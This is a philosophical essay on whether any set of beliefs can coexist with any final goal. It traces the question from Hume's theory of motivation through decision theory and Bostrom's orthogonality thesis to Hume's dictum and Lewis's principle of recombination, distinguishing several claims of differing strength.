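# Can Any Beliefs Be Combined with Any Final Goal? From the Need for Desire to Free Recombination

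## Beliefs, desires and final goals

Philosophers usually explain what someone does by citing a belief and a desire together. A man crosses the road because he wants coffee and believes the café opposite sells it. If he believed the café was shut, or wanted only to sleep, he would not cross. Philosophers have long asked how freely beliefs and desires can be combined. Perhaps a being could know everything this man knows, reason better than he does, and want nothing that any human being has ever wanted. Or perhaps some beliefs bring certain desires with them, so that some combinations of desires would be impossible for a being that understood enough.

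According to the Humean theory, the dominant position on human motivation, no belief moves anyone to act without a desire. The theory is named after the Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776). The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered intelligent agents in general, including artificial ones, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). There he proposed the "orthogonality thesis", that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning (working out what will bring about a given end).

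### What beliefs and desires do

In philosophy, to believe something is to take it to be the case, whether or not one is thinking about it. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the belief that one has a head and the belief that a mug is on the desk. An adult holds a vast number of such beliefs while attending to very few. A state is a belief because it represents the world as being some way, is available for inference and planning, and ought to change in response to evidence. Someone who believes that there is milk in the fridge should stop believing it after opening the fridge and seeing none.

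A desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about. This definition needs refining, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey *Desire* (2009) shows. If desiring something were only a disposition to act so as to bring it about, a woman with a stutter would count as desiring to stutter. The usual fix is to define a desire as a disposition to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring the thing about. Janet, who wants a yellow mango, is ready to look in the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks the mangoes are, and she still wants one on an evening when she cannot face going out. The refined definition also has awkward cases. A nervous tennis player may believe that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief itself may make him serve that way, though he does not want to double-fault. Some philosophers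 therefore define desire by pleasure, by what appears good, or by what keeps catching a person's attention. The action-based definition remains the most widely held, and it suits a discussion of goals because a goal is something an agent pursues.

Philosophers often describe the difference between beliefs and desires as one of "direction of fit". A belief is like a statement, which is wrong if it doesn't match the world, while a desire is like a command, which is fulfilled by changing the world. Few agree on what this comparison literally means. Michael Smith proposed a test: give someone the perception that a thing is not so, and see which of their states survives. A belief that it is so tends to go, whereas a desire that it be so tends to stay. Sobel and Copp, who criticise the test, worry that it departs from the original idea, on which belief and desire differ in how they depend on the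 facts, because it relies on perceptions, which can be wrong. The working definitions above need only the rough difference between a state that responds to evidence and a state that drives action, so the test doesn't have to succeed in every case.

The repaired definition of desire mentions belief, and descriptions of belief in terms of behaviour soon have to mention desire. The belief that it will rain leads a person to take an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet. Someone who enjoys getting soaked can believe that it will rain and leave the umbrella at home. So it is hard to say what either kind of state does without mentioning the other. It does not follow that any particular belief requires any particular desire, since people can agree that it will rain whether or not they mind getting wet.

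### Final and instrumental goals

People want some things for their own sake and other things as means. A commuter wants a train ticket so she can reach the office, and she wants to reach the office so she can earn her pay. If this chain ends with the welfare of her children, that is her final goal, and her earlier goals in the chain are instrumental. A person can also want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own sake and also because he sleeps badly when she does not.

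Beliefs control instrumental goals. Once the commuter learns the trains are on strike, she stops wanting the ticket, and nobody thinks this counts against Hume or Bostrom. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to revise its subgoals routinely as it learns more. The dispute is about final goals, which serve no further end and so can't become pointless in this way when the facts turn out differently. An observer can easily mistake a change in one kind of goal for a change in the other. A man who abandons a lifelong ambition after reading a book may have changed a final goal, or he may have discovered that the ambition would never bring him the respect he really wanted.

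### Hume's claims

The Humean position goes back to Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will", and that reason can never oppose passion in directing the will. He used "passion" for a family of states that includes desire. In an earlier section, *Of liberty and necessity*, he lists desire and aversion, grief and joy, and hope and fear among the passions that arise immediately from good or evil, pain or pleasure. Reason, for him, discovers relations between ideas and relations of cause and effect. It can show a merchant what his accounts add up to, but the sum matters to him because he has debts to pay and things to buy. Hume concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

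Hume also claimed that passions do not represent anything. A passion, he wrote, is "an original existence" and has no "representative quality" that would make it a copy of anything else. A man's anger no more refers to some further object than his being thirsty does, or his being more than five feet tall. Only things that represent can conflict with the truth, so a passion cannot. In this context, he found nothing unreasonable in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when a person chooses means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, he held, the fault strictly lies with the judgement.

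Hume treats means separately. A person's willing of an action as a means is "only secondary", and he becomes indifferent to the action once he discovers that it would not produce the intended effect. Similarly, his longing for some fruit that he imagined to be delicious ends when someone convinces him that he was mistaken. Hume thus tied a great many desires closely to beliefs, but he is still a Humean about motivation.

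Hume anticipated the objection that people often seem to act on cool reflection, without passion. He replied that some passions are calm. Benevolence, love of life and kindness to children can move a person while producing so little emotion that people mistake them for reason. This reply makes his position harder to refute by introspection, and critics would add that it also makes the position harder to test.

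### The modern theory in two parts

Present-day Humeans usually make two claims. The first is that no one acts without a desire. As Law puts it in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, a person may believe anything at all and will still need a separate desire before being moved to act. The second is that beliefs and desires are distinct states, or "distinct existences", a phrase Humeans take from Hume. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, takes this to mean that the existence of one does not imply the existence of the other. The corresponding claim about possibility is separability, which says that for any one belief and any one desire, it is possible to have either without the other. Sinhababu calls the view fairly intuitive, and points out that two people with exactly the same beliefs may act very differently if their desires differ, and that two people with the same desires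 may act differently if their beliefs differ.

Both parts concern what explains an action, not what would justify it. A wish to inherit, together with the belief that poison will bring the inheritance sooner, may completely explain a murder.

Critics have argued for decades that the strength of the necessity of desire depends on what "desire" means. If a desire is any state that can cause action when combined with a belief about means, the claim is close to true by definition, and a conviction that one ought to keep a promise would count as a desire whenever it led someone to keep one. If "desire" means something richer, the claim is substantial and may be false. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, gives a richer account, on which desires also direct attention and cause pleasure and displeasure as their satisfaction comes to seem more or less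 likely. The desire not to miss a flight, for instance, brings anxiety in a traffic jam and relief at the gate. He argues that desires of this kind explain human deliberation better than rival theories do, even in the cases that opponents offer as counterexamples. The broad definition used above, a state that disposes its holder to bring something about, is closer to the first meaning. On that definition the necessity of desire is easy to establish, and the more interesting question is whether beliefs and desires really are distinct.

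Humeans also disagree about where desires may come from. Smith, who counts himself a Humean, thinks that every action has a desire and a belief behind it, but that reasoning can produce new desires. On his view, a rational woman who comes to believe that she would want to give money to the poor if she were fully rational will tend to start wanting to give it. Sinhababu thinks this view is too weak to count as Humean. His own theory adds a principle, "Desire Out? Desire In!", on which reasoning can change a desire only if some desire was among its premises. Without it, he argues, reason could produce new desires that oppose the old ones and would no longer be the slave of the passions. Non-Humeans such as Mark Platts and John McDowell, Smith (1989) reports, hold that cognitive states alone may be enough to constitute a reason that moves someone.

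### Four things "possible" can mean

Separability and the orthogonality thesis are both claims about what is possible. One of Bostrom's examples helps distinguish senses of "possible". He imagines an artificial intelligence whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose it is also a brilliant planner.

Such an agent is conceivable if someone can describe it in detail without contradiction. Most readers find they can, picturing it raising money, buying sieves and fending off hotel developers, all for the sake of the count.

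An agent that has rich beliefs about hotels and developers but cares only about sand is metaphysically possible if it really could exist, given what planning, believing and wanting are. This requires more than a coherent description. Suppose nothing can have rich beliefs about hotels and developers unless it cares about something besides sand. Then no such agent could exist, though the description would still sound coherent to anyone who had not noticed the connection. Similarly, someone who knows no chemistry can picture water without hydrogen.

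Something is physically possible only if the laws of nature also allow it. A counter that surveyed the whole island in an instant would break those laws, because it would need signals faster than light. One that sent out slow machines to sift the beaches would break no known law. Bostrom allows for some limits on which combinations can occur. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory to hold very complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

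Whether a sand-counter is likely depends on what people build and what evolution produces. Bostrom thinks an alien shaped by evolution would probably care about things like food, injury and offspring, and nobody has an obvious motive for building a brilliant machine to count sand. He says his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it does not make it easy in practice to give a highly intelligent agent whatever goal its makers choose.

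Whatever is likely is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is metaphysically possible, but the reverse does not hold in either case. The contested step is from what people can conceive to what could really exist.

According to Sinhababu, some Humeans take their theory to be a conceptual truth about action, so that every possible agent would need desires to act. He claims only that it holds for human beings, given what human psychology allows. He thinks it may be metaphysically possible for a moral belief alone to move a non-human agent.

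### A model with two inputs

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, represents belief and desire with separate sets of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a theory of beliefs and desires as much as of choice. Probabilities represent how strongly an agent believes that the world is one way or another, and values, or "utilities", represent how much it wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's probabilities for them. The orthodox rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility.

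The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. She would rather have it if it rains and not carry it if it's sunny. Suppose she gives rain a probability of 0.5 and values the four outcomes as follows.

| | Rain (0.5) | Dry (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 8 | 4 | 6 |
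| Go without | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and going without has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, so she takes it. Her choice depends only on which option has the higher expected utility. Adding 3 to all four values would make the expected utilities 9 and 8, and she would still take the umbrella.

A second walker assigns the same probabilities as the first, but the sign of each of her values is reversed. The expected value is −6 for taking the umbrella and −5 for going without, so she goes without. She most likes being out in the rain with no umbrella, and least likes walking in the sun without one. She is as well informed about the weather as the first walker and calculates just as accurately.

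The probabilities can also change while the values stay the same. With the original values and a probability *p* of rain, taking the umbrella is worth 4 + 4*p* and leaving it is worth 10 − 10*p*, so the first walker takes it whenever *p* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If a forecast lowers her probability to 0.3, taking it is worth 5.2 and leaving it is worth 7, so she leaves it at home. The same forecast makes the second walker decide to take hers, because with every value reversed she does the opposite of the first walker at every probability except 3/7, where neither has a preference. The two could share all their evidence without coming any closer in what they want, since in the standard model evidence changes probabilities but not the values of fully described outcomes.

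Orthodox decision theory finds no fault with either of them. It asks whether an agent's attitudes fit together, not which values are appropriate, and in that respect it is close to Hume on the scratched finger. But beliefs and values are separate in the model because decision theorists set it up that way. They write down a list of probabilities and a list of values, and can pair any list of one kind with any list of the other. The model therefore doesn't settle the point in dispute, which is whether the beliefs and final goals of an actual or possible mind could be recombined as freely.

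## Why the need for a desire does not show that any goal fits any beliefs

Decision theorists can pair any probabilities with any values because their model treats the two as separate. The Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, does not by itself show that real minds work the same way. It may appear to, because if beliefs cannot motivate on their own, learning more would seem to leave a person's final goals unchanged. But this inference treats several different claims as one, and most of the steps between them need a further premise.

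| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Necessity of desire | No one acts without a desire. |
| Separability | For any one belief and any one desire, a mind can have either without the other. |
| Free recombination | Any complete set of beliefs can coexist with any final goal. |
| Orthogonality thesis | More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. |
| Orthogonality for stable goals | The same, for final goals that an agent still has after learning, reflecting and changing itself. |
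| Likelihood and ease | Certain combinations of intelligence and goals are common, or easy to build. |

In the claims about combinations, an agent's "final goal" covers everything it pursues for its own sake, so an agent whose final goal is to count sand wants anything else only as a means to that. On a looser reading, free recombination would be too easy to establish. Even if some belief always brought a desire with it, one could add that desire to the desire to count sand and still call the agent a sand-counter.

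### Bostrom's wording and Yudkowsky's two forms

Bostrom writes that "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent. He writes "more or less any" to leave room for his few exceptions. The word "orthogonal" has caused trouble. In geometry it describes lines at right angles, but here it means that two properties can vary independently, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012).

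In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia entry that he and others last revised in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky defines the thesis as the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". He limits the thesis to tractable goals, those that someone could work out how to achieve. To test whether a goal is tractable, he imagines aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, but no payment would help them make the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

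In the weak form of the thesis, for any tractable goal, "somewhere in the design space is an agent that optimizes that goal". The design space is the set of all possible agent designs. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal". An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could then be at least as good at making them as a person the aliens paid to do it. For instance, the strong form would be false if an agent could go on wanting paperclips only because it wasn't intelligent enough to notice how pointless they were.

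Neither form of the thesis requires every design to suit every goal. Each goal needs only one suitable agent. Yudkowsky's example of a design that doesn't suit every goal is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong adds that an agent can always become less efficient, so the thesis is about highly intelligent agents. He defends the claim that such agents can exist with more or less any final goal.

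### Creatures that cannot ignore pain

To show that a conclusion doesn't follow from a premise, it is enough to describe a consistent case, even an unrealistic one, in which the premise is true and the conclusion is false. Each model below is a small imaginary set of possible minds, and any combination of beliefs and goals that no mind in the set has counts as impossible.

Suppose that every possible creature acts only from desire, and that believing an act will cause it pain always produces a desire to avoid the act. A creature that believes touching a stove will hurt then wants to keep its hand away. Necessity of desire is true here, since the belief alone never makes the creature act. But separability is false, since no creature can have the belief without the desire. Free recombination is also false, because no creature could believe that touching hot sand will hurt and care only about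 counting the grains.

A Humean may object that these creatures must have disliked pain all along, and that the belief merely directs the dislike towards the stove. Even then, recombination would fail, because every creature with beliefs about pain would have a standing aversion to it, so none could care only about counting sand.

Sinhababu's stronger version of the theory, on which reasoning can produce a new desire only if a desire was among its premises, does not help either. It restricts only reasoning, and in these creatures the belief might produce the desire without any reasoning, much as a blow produces a bruise. His whole theory could then be true of them even if free recombination failed.

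Smith defends something like this model in *The Refined Moral Problem*. He calls belief and desire "distinct existences", but he allows a rational person's belief about what she would want if fully rational to produce the desire itself. Someone who was always fully rational would presumably never have that belief without the desire. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier account of what opens intrinsic desires to reasoned criticism, and thinks the nature of agency offers a more promising one.

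Bostrom cites the Humean theory to answer an objection, and doesn't claim to derive his thesis from it. The objection is that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs, and that these beliefs would necessarily produce certain motivations. The pain-avoiders in the model act only from desire, yet the objection is correct about them. Bostrom moves from Hume's view that "some desire is required" to the view that "belief and motive are separate", and only the second view answers the objection.

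### Beliefs taken one at a time

Separability would rule out the pain-avoiders, but it is still weaker than free recombination. Consider two beliefs, that the well is poisoned and that the children drink from it, and one desire, to keep the children away from the well. Suppose every combination can occur except both beliefs without the desire.

| Believes the well is poisoned | Believes the children drink from it | Can have the desire | Can lack the desire |
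|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Someone can believe that the well is poisoned without wanting to keep the children away (second row), or believe that the children drink there without wanting to keep them away (third row). The desire can also occur without either belief, perhaps in a parent who dislikes wet clothes. So each belief and the desire are separable. But no one can hold both beliefs and lack the desire, so free recombination is false.

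The natural reply is that a person who holds both beliefs also believes their conjunction, that the well is poisoned *and* the children drink from it. If separability applies to that belief too, some possible mind must have it without the desire, and the model fails. The reply works if anyone who believes a conjunction also believes its parts. But to reach free recombination this way, a Humean must apply separability to a single belief that sums up everything an agent believes. The usual examples, in which two people agree about the weather and want different things, give little support to a claim about total world-views. And if an agent has infinitely many beliefs, no finite conjunction covers them all, and a desire might arise only in a mind that held every one.

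There is a second gap, on the side of desire, that conjoining beliefs does not close. Suppose that anyone who believes that other people exist must feel either affection or resentment towards them, though neither in particular. Someone who is only resentful has this belief without the desires that belong to affection, and someone who is only fond has it without the desires that belong to resentment. Separability therefore holds for the belief and each desire. But no one who believes in other people can lack both kinds of desire, so a mind that knew about people and cared only about sand would be impossible. Free recombination requires whole sets of beliefs to be compatible with whole sets of desires, including a set that contains only a single odd desire.

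### From beliefs to intelligence

The orthogonality thesis does not mention particular beliefs. Let *B* stand for a complete set of beliefs, *G* for a final goal and *L* for a level of intelligence. Setting aside the few exceptions, the two claims are:

- Free recombination: for every *B* and every *G*, there is a possible agent with beliefs *B* and goal *G*.
- Orthogonality: for every *L* and every *G*, there is a possible agent with intelligence *L* and goal *G*.

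An agent at level *L* must have some beliefs, but the orthogonality thesis does not specify which. Suppose a brilliant planner could have either of two world-views. The first includes the conviction that suffering is bad, and everyone who has this conviction cares about suffering. The second includes no view on the matter and is compatible with any goal. A brilliant agent could then have any goal, including counting sand, because it could have the second world-view. The orthogonality thesis would be true, but free recombination would be false, because an agent with the first world-view could not care only about sand.

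The orthogonality thesis is easier to defend than free recombination in one respect. A critic can refute free recombination by finding a belief that always brings a desire. To refute the orthogonality thesis, the critic also has to show that agents above some level of intelligence must have that belief.

Free recombination does not imply the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence as Bostrom defines it is a skill, and a set of beliefs does not fix how skilled its holder is. Two people can have all the same beliefs about the railways while one is much worse at planning a journey. Suppose that agents whose final goal is to count sand can have any beliefs, including the complete truth about the world, but that all of them plan badly. In this model free recombination is true, but no highly intelligent agent has the goal of counting sand.

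The missing premise is that if some possible agent reasons at level *L* with beliefs *B*, then for any goal *G*, some possible agent reasons at level *L* with beliefs *B* and goal *G*. It follows that any level of reasoning some possible agent reaches can be combined with any goal. But this premise is stronger than free recombination of beliefs and goals, because it covers reasoning skill as well as beliefs. Humeans who have argued that belief and desire are distinct have not thereby shown that reasoning skill and desire are distinct.

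Whether the premise is plausible depends on how a mind works. According to *Orthogonality is expensive*, goals and intelligence are perfectly separable in model-based planning, where an agent has a model of the world, a planner and a separate source of reward. Changing the reward does not change the planner. But if the same structures in a mind handle both planning and motivation, changing the goal might require damaging the skill, and the premise would need a separate argument.

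### Stable goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis can also be true of the goals agents have at a given moment but false of the goals they keep. Suppose that highly intelligent agents can have any kind of goal in the morning, but that by evening each has reflected on itself and come to care only about learning. Orthogonality for stable goals is therefore the stronger claim, since an agent must have a goal in order to keep it.

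Armstrong defends only the momentary version, a claim about which states are possible. He does not try to show that intelligence and goals vary freely as an agent develops. Yudkowsky's strong form also covers stability. It would be false if an agent that pursued paperclips found it especially hard to work out how to keep pursuing them, while an agent that pursued the welfare of all thinking creatures found this easy. People who appear to disagree about orthogonality may therefore agree about the weak form. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, grants that a paperclip-maximising genius is possible but disputes whether its goal would survive training, competition and self-modification.

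None of these claims settles which combinations are likely. If every pairing of intelligence and goal were possible, but engineers only ever built agents that care about their makers, the orthogonality thesis would be true, yet anyone who met a highly intelligent artificial agent could confidently predict its goal. Sasha Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that writers on AI often move from the claim that high intelligence can be paired with almost any goal to the claim that there is a substantial chance of dangerous goals, and sometimes to the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, finds a similar ambiguity in Bostrom's phrase "could in principle".

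When Cooper asked people in an online poll what the thesis implied, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are tiny, and Cooper concedes that the wording and a comment under one poll may have affected the results. Still, the polls suggest that readers cannot tell from the thesis's name alone which claim they are accepting.

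Bostrom thinks some pairings are easier to produce than others. He expects that it would be easier to build an artificial intelligence with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, than one with human-like values. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), scenarios in which a brilliant agent pursues a bizarre goal are highly unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. If so, evolution would rarely or never produce such an agent. This would count against the thesis only if learning depended on such needs in every possible mind, including minds that did not evolve.

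Some versions of the thesis are weaker still. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes it to be roughly that an AI system's intelligence doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That could be true even if only two goals were open to highly intelligent agents, since intelligence would guarantee neither. Armstrong distinguishes two corresponding ways to oppose the thesis for superintelligences that people design. Under "convergence", they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Under "incompleteness", there are large categories of goals that none of them could have. Incompleteness contradicts the orthogonality thesis even if the remaining goals vary greatly.

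### Bostrom's three routes without Hume

Since the Humean theory does not entail the orthogonality thesis, the thesis might also be true if the Humean theory were false. It would then face what Danaher calls the "motivating-belief objection". On his reconstruction, more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs, and accurate moral beliefs motivate those who hold them. Highly intelligent agents will therefore be less able to have goals that these beliefs forbid. Bostrom offers three ways in which his thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own.

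His first suggestion is that an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produce. Suppose a sand-counter's belief that the beach is burning its hands gives it a motive of strength 3 to stop, but its desire to finish the count has strength 10, so it carries on. Danaher doubts that this would work for moral beliefs, because a moral belief seems to give its holder a decisive reason and so would motivate very strongly. But a decisive reason need not produce an irresistible motive. A woman can be convinced that she must own up to a mistake and still be too frightened to do it. Anyone who accepts that this happens has little reason to deny that a desire could outweigh a moral belief.

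The suggestion has two other weaknesses. First, an overridden motive still exists. If the sand-counter could work just as fast on a shaded beach, it would move, so it has a second final goal besides the count. Bostrom's premise is that strong desires could lead an agent to pursue any course of action. This doesn't show that any goal could be an agent's only one. Second, he has to assume that beliefs leave the strong desire in place. If becoming convinced that the count was worthless would end the sand-counter's desire for it, no desire would remain to override the other motive. The argument therefore depends on a limited form of free recombination, in which very strong desires can be combined with any beliefs.

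Bostrom's second suggestion is that even arbitrarily high intelligence might not require the beliefs that motivate. He relies here on his thesis needing only one suitable set of beliefs at each level of intelligence. Danaher at first found this puzzling, since means-end reasoning seems to include the ability to form accurate beliefs, but he is more sympathetic in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). There he compares the suggestion with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps creatures to survive, which might sometimes include false beliefs. Danaher notes that human designers would presumably try to build machines that acquire true beliefs. But he adds that Bostrom needs only the more modest claim that high intelligence may not entail true beliefs in every domain, which is harder to defeat.

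How well the suggestion works depends on which beliefs motivate. It fails if ordinary factual beliefs do, such as the belief that a certain act will hurt someone, because an agent that makes plans involving people could hardly avoid such beliefs. The pain-avoiders show that the need for a desire does not prevent these beliefs from motivating. The suggestion is much stronger if only evaluative beliefs motivate, such as the belief that hurting someone is wrong. A shoplifter needs to know which acts the staff will object to, but can know this without agreeing with them. Likewise, Yudkowsky describes a paperclip maximiser that predicts with extreme accuracy what people will call good, but never uses their standard to choose what to do. A critic may say that this agent doesn't really understand goodness. On Bostrom's definition of intelligence, that would matter only if it made the agent's predictions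 or plans worse.

Bostrom's last suggestion is that a highly intelligent system might be so alien that it had no clear counterparts to human beliefs and desires. He adds that the suggestion works if someone could build such a system to pursue any given final goal, and Danaher fairly objects that this does little more than restate the thesis. Such a system is also hardly possible on the broad working definitions of belief and desire, because a system that predicts well almost certainly has beliefs and a system with a final goal has a desire.

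A planner without desires is easier to find on richer definitions of desire. If having a desire requires feeling pleasure and displeasure, as Sinhababu thinks, a machine that feels nothing but can plan would count as one. Such a machine would avoid one obstacle to combining any beliefs with any goal, which is that some beliefs bring desires with them in humans. But it wouldn't follow that the machine could have any final goal. For all anyone has shown, it might be capable only of one narrow kind of goal, such as keeping some quantity steady.

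## The case from distinct existences

A Humean can also argue for free recombination without mentioning motivation. Many philosophers believe that the existence of one thing never requires the existence of another, separate thing. If they are right, and if an agent's beliefs and goals are separate, then no set of beliefs could require its holder to have a particular goal or rule one out.

1. An agent's complete set of beliefs and its final goal are distinct existences. They are two things, and neither is part of the other.
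2. There are no necessary connections between distinct existences.
3. So if some possible agent has the beliefs *B*, and some possible agent has the final goal *G*, nothing makes it impossible for *B* and *G* to occur together.
4. So for every *B* and every *G*, there is a possible agent with beliefs *B* and goal *G*.

Philosophers call the claim in step 2 "Hume's dictum". The argument is about complete sets of beliefs, so it is not vulnerable to cases like the poisoned well, where two beliefs together require a desire that neither requires alone. It also covers minds with a single odd goal, since a goal distinct from all others could exist without them. To reach the orthogonality thesis, a Humean would add that reasoning skill is distinct from both beliefs and goals, and then combine all three.

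### Hume's separability principle

Hume argues for the dictum from what people can think of separately. His separability principle, in the *Treatise*, is that different objects are distinguishable, and that distinguishable objects are "separable by the thought and imagination". In *Hume's Separability Principle, his Dictum, and their Implications*, Clay reconstructs how the dictum follows from this principle and two further assumptions. The first is that whatever someone can clearly conceive is possible. The second is that anyone who can conceive one thing without another can also conceive that the one exists while the other does not.

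Suppose, for example, that smoke and fire are distinct but that smoke requires fire to exist. Then smoke without fire is impossible, so no one can clearly conceive it. But since smoke and fire are distinct, someone can conceive smoke without fire, and so can conceive that there is smoke and no fire. This is a contradiction, so smoke does not require fire. The same reasoning applies to any two distinct things, and Hume concludes that "There is no object, which implies the existence of any other". The argument depends on the contested step from what people can conceive to what is possible.

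The separability principle also needs revision. Hume thought that a complex idea could not exist without the simple ideas that compose it, even though it is not identical to any of them. The philosopher Hsueh Qu noticed that this contradicts the principle. Qu's solution, which Clay accepts, limits the principle to things that are neither identical nor related as whole and part. Two complexes ABC and CDE, which share the component C, can then exist without each other, but neither can exist without C.

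The repair matters for minds because beliefs and goals may share components. A desire to count grains of sand and a belief that beaches contain sand both seem to involve the idea of sand. Either can occur without the other, but neither can occur in a mind that has no idea of sand. So free recombination needs an exception for goals that an agent lacks the concepts to have. The exception is minor for a Humean, since an agent as intelligent as those Bostrom discusses could presumably form the idea of sand.

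### Lewis's principle of recombination

Hume's dictum rules out necessary connections, but it does not list what is possible. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) tried to provide such a list in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). According to his principle of recombination, duplicates of parts of possible worlds can be put together in any arrangement, size and shape permitting. If a dragon is possible and a unicorn is possible, then so is a dragon next to a unicorn, provided there is room for both. Lewis wanted to leave no arbitrary gaps among the possibilities.

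A duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, which are those it has because of what it is like in itself. Segal (2015), in *Half-Hearted Humeanism*, explains that the principle covers only these because other properties can conflict. If one object coexists with a dinosaur and another is in a world that never contains dinosaurs, no world could contain both objects with those properties. Lewis also had a reason to speak of duplicates rather than the original things. Saul Kripke argued that people could not have had different biological origins. If he is right, Bob could not exist in a world where his mother never produced an egg, but someone exactly like him could.

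To apply the principle to minds, imagine Ann, a geologist who knows almost everything about beaches, and Ben, a miser whose only final goal is to count his coins. Suppose that some part of Ann's brain accounts for her beliefs, and some part of Ben's accounts for his goal. By Lewis's principle, there could be a being with duplicates of both parts in one skull. The Humean hopes that this being would know what Ann knows and want only what Ben wants.

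### Are beliefs and desires distinct?

Smith used the separability of belief and desire as a premise in moral philosophy. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), he sets out three claims that seem plausible separately but inconsistent together: that moral judgements express beliefs, that anyone who makes a moral judgement necessarily has some motive to act on it, and that motives consist partly of desires. Together they seem to imply a necessary connection between a certain kind of belief and a certain kind of desire. Smith objects that there is no such connection, because "Believing some state of the world obtains is one thing", and what someone wants to do in the light of that belief is another.

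Smith keeps all three claims by holding that only a rational person is bound to have the desire. He quotes Michael Stocker's account of illness, apathy and despair, in which a person may see all the good there is to be done and have no will to do it. Smith counts such a person as irrational but possible. The connection is a rational requirement, as he later put it, and people can fail to meet it. So the separability he defends does not make every combination of beliefs and desires rational. A Humean who uses it to support the orthogonality thesis must add that an agent can break such a requirement and still be very good at prediction and planning. The depressed person does not settle this, since despair tends to make people plan badly too.

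Some opponents of the Humean theory believe in "besires", single states that are each both a belief and a desire. *Against a Besire Theory of Moral Judgment* gives a reason to think that moral judgements are not besires, because a change in a person's bodily condition may remove the desire but not the belief. A man with flu might lose all desire to help his neighbour move house but still believe that he ought to. If the belief outlasts the desire, they were never one state. This is good evidence that there are two states in these human cases. But it does not show that the two can exist separately in every possible mind, and it concerns only one belief and one desire at a time.

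Some desires do seem to have beliefs as parts. Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, discusses the view, defended by Smith, that an instrumental desire consists partly of the further desire and the means-end belief that explain it. On this view, a commuter who wants a ticket as a means of getting to work could not have that desire without believing that the ticket would help her get there. A Humean can accept this, because free recombination concerns only final goals.

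Cox also discusses a similar view about introspective beliefs, or beliefs about one's own mental states. If the belief that one wants coffee consists partly of wanting coffee, no one could have the belief without the desire. A complete set of beliefs normally includes beliefs about one's own desires, so Ann's complete set could not be combined with Ben's goal. Even if introspective beliefs do not contain desires, combining Ann's beliefs with Ben's goal would produce a being who falsely believed that she had Ann's desires. The sensible version of free recombination therefore leaves out beliefs about the agent's own mind and covers everything else that Ann knows. This weakens the claim slightly but does not affect the orthogonality thesis, which needs only one suitable set of beliefs for each goal.

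### Why believe the dictum?

Philosophers use Hume's dictum much more often than they argue for it, as deRosset points out in *Production and Necessity* (2008). Jessica Wilson (2010) examines the reasons for believing the dictum, which she formulates as the claim that there are no metaphysically necessary connections between distinct things of intrinsic types. She notes that its present-day supporters do not accept Hume's own arguments and have not replaced them. Some have suggested that the dictum is analytic, or true because of what its words mean, like "bachelors are unmarried". Others have suggested that it is synthetic a priori, meaning that people can know it by intuition, without observation, though its truth doesn't follow from the meanings of words. Wilson finds a good initial case for each suggestion but argues that both cases fail. She ends with two ways a Humean might still support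 the dictum indirectly.

The suggestion that the dictum is analytic creates a problem for the argument about minds. If "distinct" means "able to exist apart", the dictum is true by definition, but then showing that beliefs and goals are distinct requires showing that they can exist apart, which was the point in dispute. If "distinct" means only that neither thing is the other or part of it, it is much easier to show that beliefs and goals are distinct, but the dictum is no longer true by definition and needs other support.

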